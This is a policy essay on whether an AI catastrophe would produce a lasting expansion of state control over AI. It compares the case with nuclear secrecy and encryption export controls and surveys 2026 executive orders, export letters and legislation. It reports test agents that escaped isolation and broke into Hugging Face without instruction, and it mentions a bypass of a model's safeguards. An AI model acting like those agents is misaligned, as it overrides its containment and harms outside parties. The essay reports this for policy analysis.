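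This was a smaller concession than it sounds. The Federal Register (1996), the government's journal of regulations, says the Commerce Department was "imposing" new combined controls on the transferred products. Exports to every destination still needed approval, initially case by case, and the Justice Department gained a vote on them. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), a bulletin from a Washington civil liberties group, complained that exports were still controlled and that key recovery would create a global surveillance system without privacy safeguards.

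The president's legal authority for the change was itself an emergency power. The statute behind ordinary export controls had expired in August 1994, and he had declared a national emergency to keep its rules in force. The executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) relied on that emergency to regulate encryption. Apart from a short revival of the old statute, American export controls rested on this emergency and its successor until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

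### Foreign supply, published code, industry and the courts

Foreign companies could sell encryption products that American companies could not export. Export law normally discouraged controls on goods that buyers could easily get elsewhere, so Clinton's order suspended those provisions for encryption. In it, Clinton asserted that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing secrets. The order protected the policy from legal challenge for a while but could not stop foreign competition. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, which reduced what the United States gained by restricting its own.

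Published code weakened the controls too. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years for exporting munitions without a licence, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules exempted printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

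Officials tried to answer this by treating source code as a device. The 1996 order says the government was controlling encryption software for its "functional capacity", and the White House memorandum adds that source code "can easily and mechanically be transformed" into a working program. But people also read source code, and courts protect what people write. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California who wanted to publish an encryption method, sued, arguing that the licensing system was censorship. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It then withdrew that judgment to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in April 2000 that source code is protected speech, but didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful. The cases put pressure on the government but never settled that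 question.

By the end of the decade, software companies, banks and privacy campaigners were asking for the controls to be lifted, and more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax them. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review. Anyone could publish source code on the internet after notifying the government.

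The remaining controls have almost no effect on ordinary programmers. Military encryption is still on the Munitions List, and exports to embargoed countries remain restricted. Companies must submit some commercial products for classification or report them each year. Since 2021, people who publish source code that uses standard methods have not had to notify the government.

It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because they all grew at the same time. Foreign supply and published code probably mattered more than the courts, since they would have made the controls useless even if the government had won every case. Industry lobbied for the change. The government still wanted to read foreign messages after it loosened export controls. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had been secretly working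 to weaken commercial encryption products, so the government may have given up export controls partly because it had found another form of control.

### Which parts of AI resemble each

The government could safely stop owning nuclear fuel because it could still keep track of it. Enriched uranium was scarce, only large plants could produce it, and inspectors could weigh it. Code, however, can be copied for free without removing the original, so export officials had no way to know how many copies of PGP existed or who had them.

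AI depends on both physical equipment and information that can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues for controlling the equipment. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. A government can deny someone chips and can count how many a company has. A handful of firms dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture, and the machines that print their circuits. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because people can easily copy and share them. Chips and data centres therefore resemble uranium and enrichment plants, and a government that took control of them in an emergency could keep that control for a long time.

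The resemblance is limited, because almost nobody outside government had a use for enriched uranium in 1946, while companies buy AI chips for ordinary business. Chips also improve every few years, so a rule that covers only the most powerful hardware today may cover ordinary equipment later. Sastry and colleagues warn that better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs, and that some narrow models may be dangerous without using much of it. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1946.

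Published model weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run, are much more like PGP. Once people in several countries have copies, a ban on further distribution mostly affects those who obey it. However, a single programmer could write strong encryption at home, while developing a new frontier model still takes a large data centre. A government could therefore restrict who trains new models even though it could not recall published ones. The protection that American courts began to extend to source code may also be weaker for weights, because source code expresses ideas that programmers can read, while a file of weights is billions of numbers that even its makers struggle to interpret. A court could decide that weights are a device, as the Clinton administration said of encryption.

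Unpublished weights and training methods are closer to bomb designs, since a few organisations hold them and can keep them secret. The 1946 Act would be a precedent for a law that made dangerous AI research secret from its creation. Such a law would be harder to pass now, because in 1946 the government already owned nearly all of the nuclear industry and few private owners could object. Private companies own today's leading models and the data centres that run them. If the government took over these assets, it would have to pay compensation and would face opponents that the Atomic Energy Commission never had. Secrecy rules would cost it much less, and access permits like those of 1955 could win over the companies that received them.

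Foreign competition could loosen or tighten state control. It helped end the reactor monopoly and the encryption controls, because American officials or companies feared losing a market or a lead to foreign rivals. India's nuclear test led to tighter nuclear secrecy, because officials feared that other countries would build the same weapon. If a foreign company publishes a powerful AI model, the government may decide either that controls on American companies have become pointless or that it should restrict chips and research more tightly to slow the next one. Its choice would probably depend on whether it sees the model mainly as a product or as a weapon.

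## Whether an AI disaster would expand state control

A disaster can cause a lasting increase in state control of AI only if it first raises that control well above what it would have been otherwise. The histories of atomic energy and cryptography offer little evidence on whether a disaster would do this. Much would depend on whether officials and the public came to see AI models mainly as weapons, and scholars of international relations have a theory of how that happens.

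### How an issue becomes a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a leader makes a "securitizing move" by presenting an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and claiming the right to deal with it outside the ordinary rules of politics. The issue becomes securitized only when the audience, usually the public or a legislature, accepts the claim. The government could then take emergency measures without much resistance, though it need not take them.

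They thought a move is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things people already fear. A president who blamed an AI model for thousands of deaths would meet both conditions. In 2026 there were many such moves, but much less acceptance of them. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of three AI companies that the director of the CIA had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Congress has so far passed no law that treats them that way.

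The theory doesn't predict how large a response will be or which measures a government will choose. It is also easy to misuse, because an observer can call any move successful once emergency measures follow. A fair test needs separate evidence that the audience accepted the claim, such as opponents dropping their objections before the government acted.

### From the first day to the peak

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help plan an attack that kills 3,000 people in an American city. The timetable here is invented, but its pace comes from the weeks after September 11 and from the US government's dealings with AI companies in June 2026.

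On the first day, the government would respond as it would to any other attack, and its control of AI would not change, because hardly anyone would know that AI was involved. AI's role might come out days or weeks later, when investigators found the suspect's conversations with a model. They could have trouble telling whether the model had supplied something essential or only what a search engine would have found, and the public might react before they had an answer.

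Once the news broke, the company would probably withdraw the model within hours, even without an order. The president could declare a national emergency, and the Commerce Department could forbid the company to restore access without a licence. Officials could not recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are published, so they would instead try to control unpublished models and the chips needed to train new ones.

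Over the next few weeks, officials would ask about other models. Rival companies' models would probably have similar abilities, so restricting only one would be hard to justify. The government might require classified tests for models to stay on the market, and demand records showing who was using large amounts of computing power. The executive branch could attempt all of this under existing laws.

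Congress would move more slowly but could go further. It passed the Patriot Act 45 days after September 11, drawing largely on provisions the Justice Department already wanted. Several AI bills are also ready, and after a disaster their supporters could add licences for training frontier models, a ban on publishing model weights and an agency to enforce both. State control would probably peak within a year, when the new agency had started work and the emergency orders were still in force.

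The government might also respond mainly by regulating something other than AI. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, and the following year Congress required every laboratory that held certain dangerous pathogens to register and told the government to screen the people who handled them. If an attacker used a pathogen, politicians might again concentrate on laboratories and their suppliers, and AI companies could face only a few new reporting duties.

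### What existing law allows

A president who wanted to act before Congress did would have a stronger legal basis for some controls than for others.

| Control | Main authority in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Covers only exports, and using a model remotely may not be one |
| Licence to train or release a model | None that clearly applies | Would need a new law |
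| Ban on publishing weights | Export rules, if the government narrowed their exemption for published material | Free speech; copies already abroad |
| Records of computing use | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Allows the government to demand information, but not to limit use |
| Classified testing | Voluntary under an executive order of June 2026 | Doubtful whether the president could make it compulsory |
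| State direction of laboratories | Defense Production Act | Unclear how far a company must change its product; seizure would need a new law |

The legal memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranks the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising of these authorities. The Institute for Law & AI, which published the memo, concluded that a robust oversight system would almost certainly require new legislation.

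Under the export rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the department can use these letters for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chip technology to China. After a biological or chemical attack, the department could give the risk of such weapons as its reason for sending a letter. But the letter would only restrict exports, so a company that could reliably identify its American customers could go on serving them.

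The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block many kinds of foreign transaction. It requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it would fit poorly if the attacker were an American using an American model. It also exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, but its definition of national defence now covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* explains. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the law that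 required developers of especially large AI models to report on their training and safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The Act also lets the government require companies to prioritise its orders. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which was resisting the military's terms for using them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought the threat's legality depended on what the Pentagon was demanding. By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat. It instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which went beyond what the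 statute authorised, according to another essay on the legal website Lawfare. A president who wanted to take over a laboratory outright would face a 1952 precedent, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval.

State governors have emergency powers too. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* says that many state laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks but cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many let a governor suspend regulatory statutes and commandeer private property. A governor could try to use these powers on a data centre, although an order from one state would do little to stop a model running in several others.

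Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Member states remain responsible for national security, so they would do much of the secret work after an attack. China's government faces fewer obstacles. It can suspend AI services that break its rules, restrict internet access in an emergency and direct companies informally, and a court would be unlikely to stop it.

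### The June order and the Anthropic letter

The American government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 are a partial test of how it would use these powers. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI on May 21 but refused hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), by the newsletter writer binarybreakaway, quotes Trump as saying that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

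On June 2 he signed a scaled-back version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he told officials to create classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use them to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

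*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the scheme is voluntary but still builds significant institutions for reviewing models. Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026), a conservative critique, objects that the scheme moves judgements about AI from an open standards agency to the NSA and the Treasury, which will make them in secret. Both descriptions fit Higgs's distinction between scale and scope, since the order gives security agencies a new role at little budgetary cost.

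Ten days later, on June 12, the government imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

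The dispute began when a company that worked with both sides, reportedly Amazon, found a way round Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the flaw could enable a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government's motives are hard to judge because it is hostile to Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

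The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. People who use a model over the internet never see its weights or code, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. One affected business sued on June 23.

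The government let selected organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN; Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Fox Business). After the easing began, Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* described the legal authority for the controls as unsettled. No court has rejected that authority, so it remains available for the next emergency, like the secrecy rule in the *Progressive* case.

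In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing these "and future models", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), which cites Reuters. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". The June 2 order did not require either company to submit its models for approval, but the letter to Anthropic had shown what might happen to a company that refused.

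### The Hugging Face breach and the autumn

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

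The harm was more concrete than anything known to have resulted from Fable's flaw, but the federal response was milder. OpenAI voluntarily paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but its inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026).

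One reason for the difference may be that an order cutting off customers would not have affected agents inside a company's own test. Another may be that OpenAI had contained the agents by the time the public learned they were responsible. Whatever the reason, the federal response in 2026 did not increase with the harm, so it is risky to predict the response to a disaster from the number of victims alone.

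On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the accord doesn't support putting these commitments into law immediately but says that doing so may make sense "over time".

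Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), it will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The Justice Department then created a task force to coordinate its cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Neither body can license a model, but both could give a president experienced staff and proposals after an attack.

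State governments went further than the federal government. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of laws requiring companies to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and in Illinois to undergo safety audits. Legislators passed these laws without a mass-casualty disaster, so they are part of the baseline for judging how much a disaster would expand state control.

On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor. This changed no law, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). It has not moved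 since it went to a Senate committee in September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, but Trump could veto it.

Some companies were also asking for limits that week. In *Call Me A Radical*, a report for The Epoch Times, Phillips (2026) writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to progress past successive levels of ability. The next day Amazon unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Customers can alter it and run it on their own machines, so a withdrawal order would not reach their copies.

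None of these events was a mass-casualty attack, and apart from the Anthropic letter the federal response was mostly voluntary. Officials were willing to stretch an old law to shut down a model within a day, even though the president had promised not to require licences. But these events are weak evidence of how Congress would behave after thousands of deaths, and they all happened under one president who had a particular quarrel with one company.

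### Plans for an AI crisis

A government that has planned for a disaster may still expand its powers, but it will probably improvise less. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that most governments plan badly for AI because they start by trying to predict which risks are most likely. The process behind Britain's risk register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years, and it treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than a possible emergency.

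They suggest starting from what a government would need to be able to do. They collected scenarios in four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that lets a small group concentrate power. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, which gives eight combinations. They then asked whether each government capability would apply in a scenario, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work, and what harm it might do to others.

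Coordination within government and with other countries helped in the most scenarios and ranked near the top under almost every strategy. The exception was a strategy that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Under that strategy, coordination within government qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model qualified in 32%, more than any other capability. The capabilities that only the very worst cases required were also forms of containment. They covered computing power, models, their deployment and the infrastructure around them, which are the main targets of the controls in the table above.

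These results are early, since the researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. They call the numbers illustrative. Their work suggests that planning could either limit or aid the expansion of state power that the ratchet thesis predicts. A plan could stop a frightened government from taking every power it could, because officials would already know which ones were useful. But it would also give them a tested list of strong powers to ask for while opponents were silent, much as Tushnet's account of emergencies predicts. Biological and cyber crises seemed easier to handle with existing institutions than loss of control did. If that holds up, a misuse disaster would give governments less reason to create new powers than an AI system that escaped human control would.

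### Crackdown or restraint

A crackdown after a disaster seems likely, given how little it took for the government to withdraw two models in June 2026. Many people already fear AI. In a poll that the Cato Institute cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, Sanders told the Senate that 81% of Americans believe Congress is not doing enough to regulate AI. People who hold these views would need little persuading to support a crackdown after an attack.

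Industry opposition is also weaker than it might appear. In September 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Days before the Commerce letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, though he also wanted protection against political favouritism. Large companies could probably bear the cost of a licence more easily than their smaller rivals.

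Some on the left want public ownership of AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalising them, partly because they are becoming embedded in the security state. Pentagon officials want the military to have unrestricted use of the companies' models. These groups disagree about most other things, but Higgs's image of a logjam suggests that in a crisis each might accept the other's measures to get its own.

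The AI industry's influence and fear of losing to China might restrain the state after a disaster. The May draft of Trump's order is an example of that influence if the reports about Sacks are right, because he seems to have stopped it by objecting on the day of the signing. Sanders complained that technology companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on campaigns and lobbying. Public horror doesn't always overcome organised opposition. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a large majority of Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers, but the Senate blocked them. However, gun owners are numerous and many vote on the issue, while few people would vote to defend an AI company whose product had helped to kill thousands.

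Libertarian writers would also resist. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that people have called for central control in every major technological revolution. After Sanders's speech, a Cato Institute commentary warned that declaring an emergency too early could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real one came later. In securitization theory's terms, repeated failed moves might tire the audience. They could equally prepare the audience to accept a later move, since people who had heard the warnings for years might feel that an attack had proved the warnings right.

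Competition with China would limit some controls more than others. Once the first shock had passed, a president would find it hard to defend a long general pause or a licensing rule that delayed American training runs for months, because either would seem to help Chinese developers. Secrecy, guarded laboratories and early government access would slow the leading companies much less, and officials could present them as ways to stay ahead.

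The controls most likely to appear at the peak are therefore those the executive can impose quickly and that leave the biggest developers running, such as withdrawal orders, compulsory testing and reports on computing use. Licensing would require Congress to act while the public was still frightened. A ban on publishing model weights would be more likely if the attacker had used an open-weight model, although foreign developers could ignore it. Nationalisation is the least likely, because the government could get most of what it wanted from the laboratories through contracts, classified work and the threat of another letter.

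## Whether control of AI would outlast the danger

Suppose that a year has passed since the invented attack in which someone used an AI model to help kill 3,000 people. The attacker is in prison, and nobody has managed a second attack. State control of AI is at its peak. The government has ordered the model off the market, made classified testing compulsory and required cloud companies to report who is training large models. Congress has created an agency that licenses frontier models and enforces a ban on publishing their weights. The Pentagon directs part of the laboratories' work under the Defense Production Act. This response is stronger than the events of 2026 make likely, but assuming it lets us trace what happens to each of the main controls as the state pulls back.

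### From the peak onward

The table gives the most probable state of each control ten years after the attack. These are judgements that depend on how closely AI resembles each precedent.

| Control | Ten years after the attack | Closest precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Order withdrawing the model | Gone within months, but the government could issue another | The Anthropic letter of June 2026 |
| Classified testing | Still compulsory | Nuclear secrecy |
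| Records of computing use | In force if Congress passed them as a law | Tax withholding; Biden's 2023 reporting rule |
| Licence to train or release | In force, but narrower | Reactor licences; encryption export licences |
| Ban on publishing weights | Still law, with little effect on foreign models | Encryption export controls |
| State direction of laboratories | Gone, leaving large government contracts | The railways, 1918–20 |

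The withdrawal order would probably be lifted first. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to redeploy its models after 18 days, once it had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. After 3,000 deaths the wait would be longer, and the company might retire the model for good. But it would want to sell a successor, and officials would find it hard to refuse one that had passed their own tests.

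The June order also left behind promises from Anthropic to give government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on threats, and a share of its computing power for testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that the market had returned to the status quo, but that the company still faced the risk of another shutdown. Little of the government's added control therefore remained, especially as Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. Still, losing its best product for 18 days gives the company a strong reason to treat the government's next request as mandatory.

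Classified testing is the control most likely to stay. A permanent agency would run it at little cost, and most voters would never notice it. Large companies might come to like it, because a pass from the NSA would reassure customers and a small rival might struggle to get one. Testing could also become compulsory without a disaster, so the ratchet accounts only for the parts of the testing regime that would not have come anyway. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, said that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. In September, six companies voluntarily promised outside audits. By early December, the Super Intelligence Force had told frontier developers to hire their auditors by December 31, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet*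 (2026).

Record-keeping on computing use could last, as tax withholding did, because the cloud companies' software would compile the records with little work from anyone else. But Biden's 2023 reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it. No company had come to depend on the rule, and the president needed only a signature to revoke it. A reporting duty that Congress wrote into law would be much harder to remove.

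The history of reactors suggests that a licensing requirement would survive, while the history of encryption suggests that it might shrink to a single review and then a notice. The definition of a covered model could decide which happens. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $800 million when the law passed would cost $100 million three years later, and new models of the same ability would escape the law without anyone repealing it.

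The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Sanders plans to reintroduce, would let the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence decide what counts as "advanced" AI and adjust the threshold as the technology develops (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Officials could raise the threshold to exempt older models or lower it to cover more of the industry.

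A ban on publishing weights would stop mattering much once foreign developers ignored it, but it would probably stay in law for years afterwards. State direction of the laboratories would end soonest after the withdrawal order, because it would burden rich companies that want to choose their own customers, as government operation burdened the railway owners. The Interstate Commerce Commission gained power from the railway episode, and the AI agency might also gain power.

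### Why control of AI might last longer than wartime controls

Japan's surrender removed the reason for rationing petrol, but no event could end the danger from AI so clearly, because a capability that one laboratory has demonstrated stays possible, and others learn to reproduce it. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics processor reach the performance of frontier models within a year. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also includes a test from October 2026 on the Firefox web browser. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Arresting every attacker would not remove that capability. Each new frontier model would also give officials a new danger to cite, and a judge who wanted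 to declare the emergency over, as Holmes was prepared to do, would have no date to point to.

Control might also last because the government can supervise the few companies that make the chips and run the data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited reports that Asian data centres had spare capacity and that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, had delayed its releases. Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, now requires some foreign cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

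This supervision has gaps. The Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling chips to China, and handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce didn't put the company on its trade blacklist until November 2026. All of this happened without a mass-casualty attack, so tighter chip rules are to be expected even without a disaster. A disaster would add to the controls officials are already building.

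AI could also make control cheaper by reducing the number of people needed for surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. At that ratio the United States would need almost 2 million. Software that reads messages and flags suspicious ones could do much of the work with a tiny fraction of the staff, so a state could keep up surveillance long after the expense would otherwise have led it to stop.

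AI companies already screen some requests to their models. Anthropic's classifiers check for signs of a cyberattack, and the company set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. After an attack, the government might require every provider to screen for requests about biology or explosives as well. Most users would notice only an occasional refusal, and hardly anyone would connect it to a law. A later government could add political subjects to the list of what the same software screens for. That would take much less effort than building a secret police, though nothing in the 2026 American proposals calls for it.

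Secrecy is perhaps the strongest reason to expect testing to stay, because it hides the evidence that would show whether the tests are still needed. Under the White House order of June 2, officials share the results of the classified tests with developers only "as appropriate". The order has no expiry date and gives nobody a right that a court could enforce. The letter to Anthropic ten days later disclosed even less. It "did not provide specific details of its national security concern", according to a company statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

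Anthropic could answer the government in June because it could run its own comparison. It says that all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration of an attack as Fable 5. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But outsiders could repeat the comparison. If the government relied on a classified benchmark, neither the company nor Congress as a whole could check its case.

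### What would loosen the ratchet

AI's commercial value makes the broadest controls harder to keep. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, but none had shipped. If lobbying can loosen a control on sales to the country's main rival, it could probably loosen a licensing requirement that delays an American company's products. Companies that already hold licences might want to keep the requirement, because it would hold back their competitors.

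Foreign models add to this pressure. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on a study of open-weight models, says that Chinese models' share of companies' use on OpenRouter, a service offering many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Many large companies buy their AI elsewhere, so the national share is probably much lower. But the rise shows that customers will switch when a foreign model is good enough and cheap.

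In July, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, White House officials hinted that they might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by that weekend, including Microsoft, IBM, Google and OpenAI. After an attack that used an open-weight model, many of them might stay quiet for a year. But they would still have the same customers and interests afterwards, and those interests would matter during retrenchment.

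Courts would probably limit a ban on publishing model weights more than they would limit testing. A researcher who wants to publish weights knows that the law is stopping him and can argue that it restricts his speech. A company that fails a secret test may prefer to negotiate, and its customers may never learn that it failed. The export control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most of the usual court review of agency actions, so challengers have to argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. The encryption cases took years and ended without a final ruling, so courts may help most by making officials unsure that they would win.

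Open-weight models limit how long control of any particular capability can do good. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January. Its latest estimate for cyber skills, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), is longer. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

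Later estimates of the general gap range more widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On December 3 he found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on renting chips and American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The size of the gap is therefore partly a result of policy.

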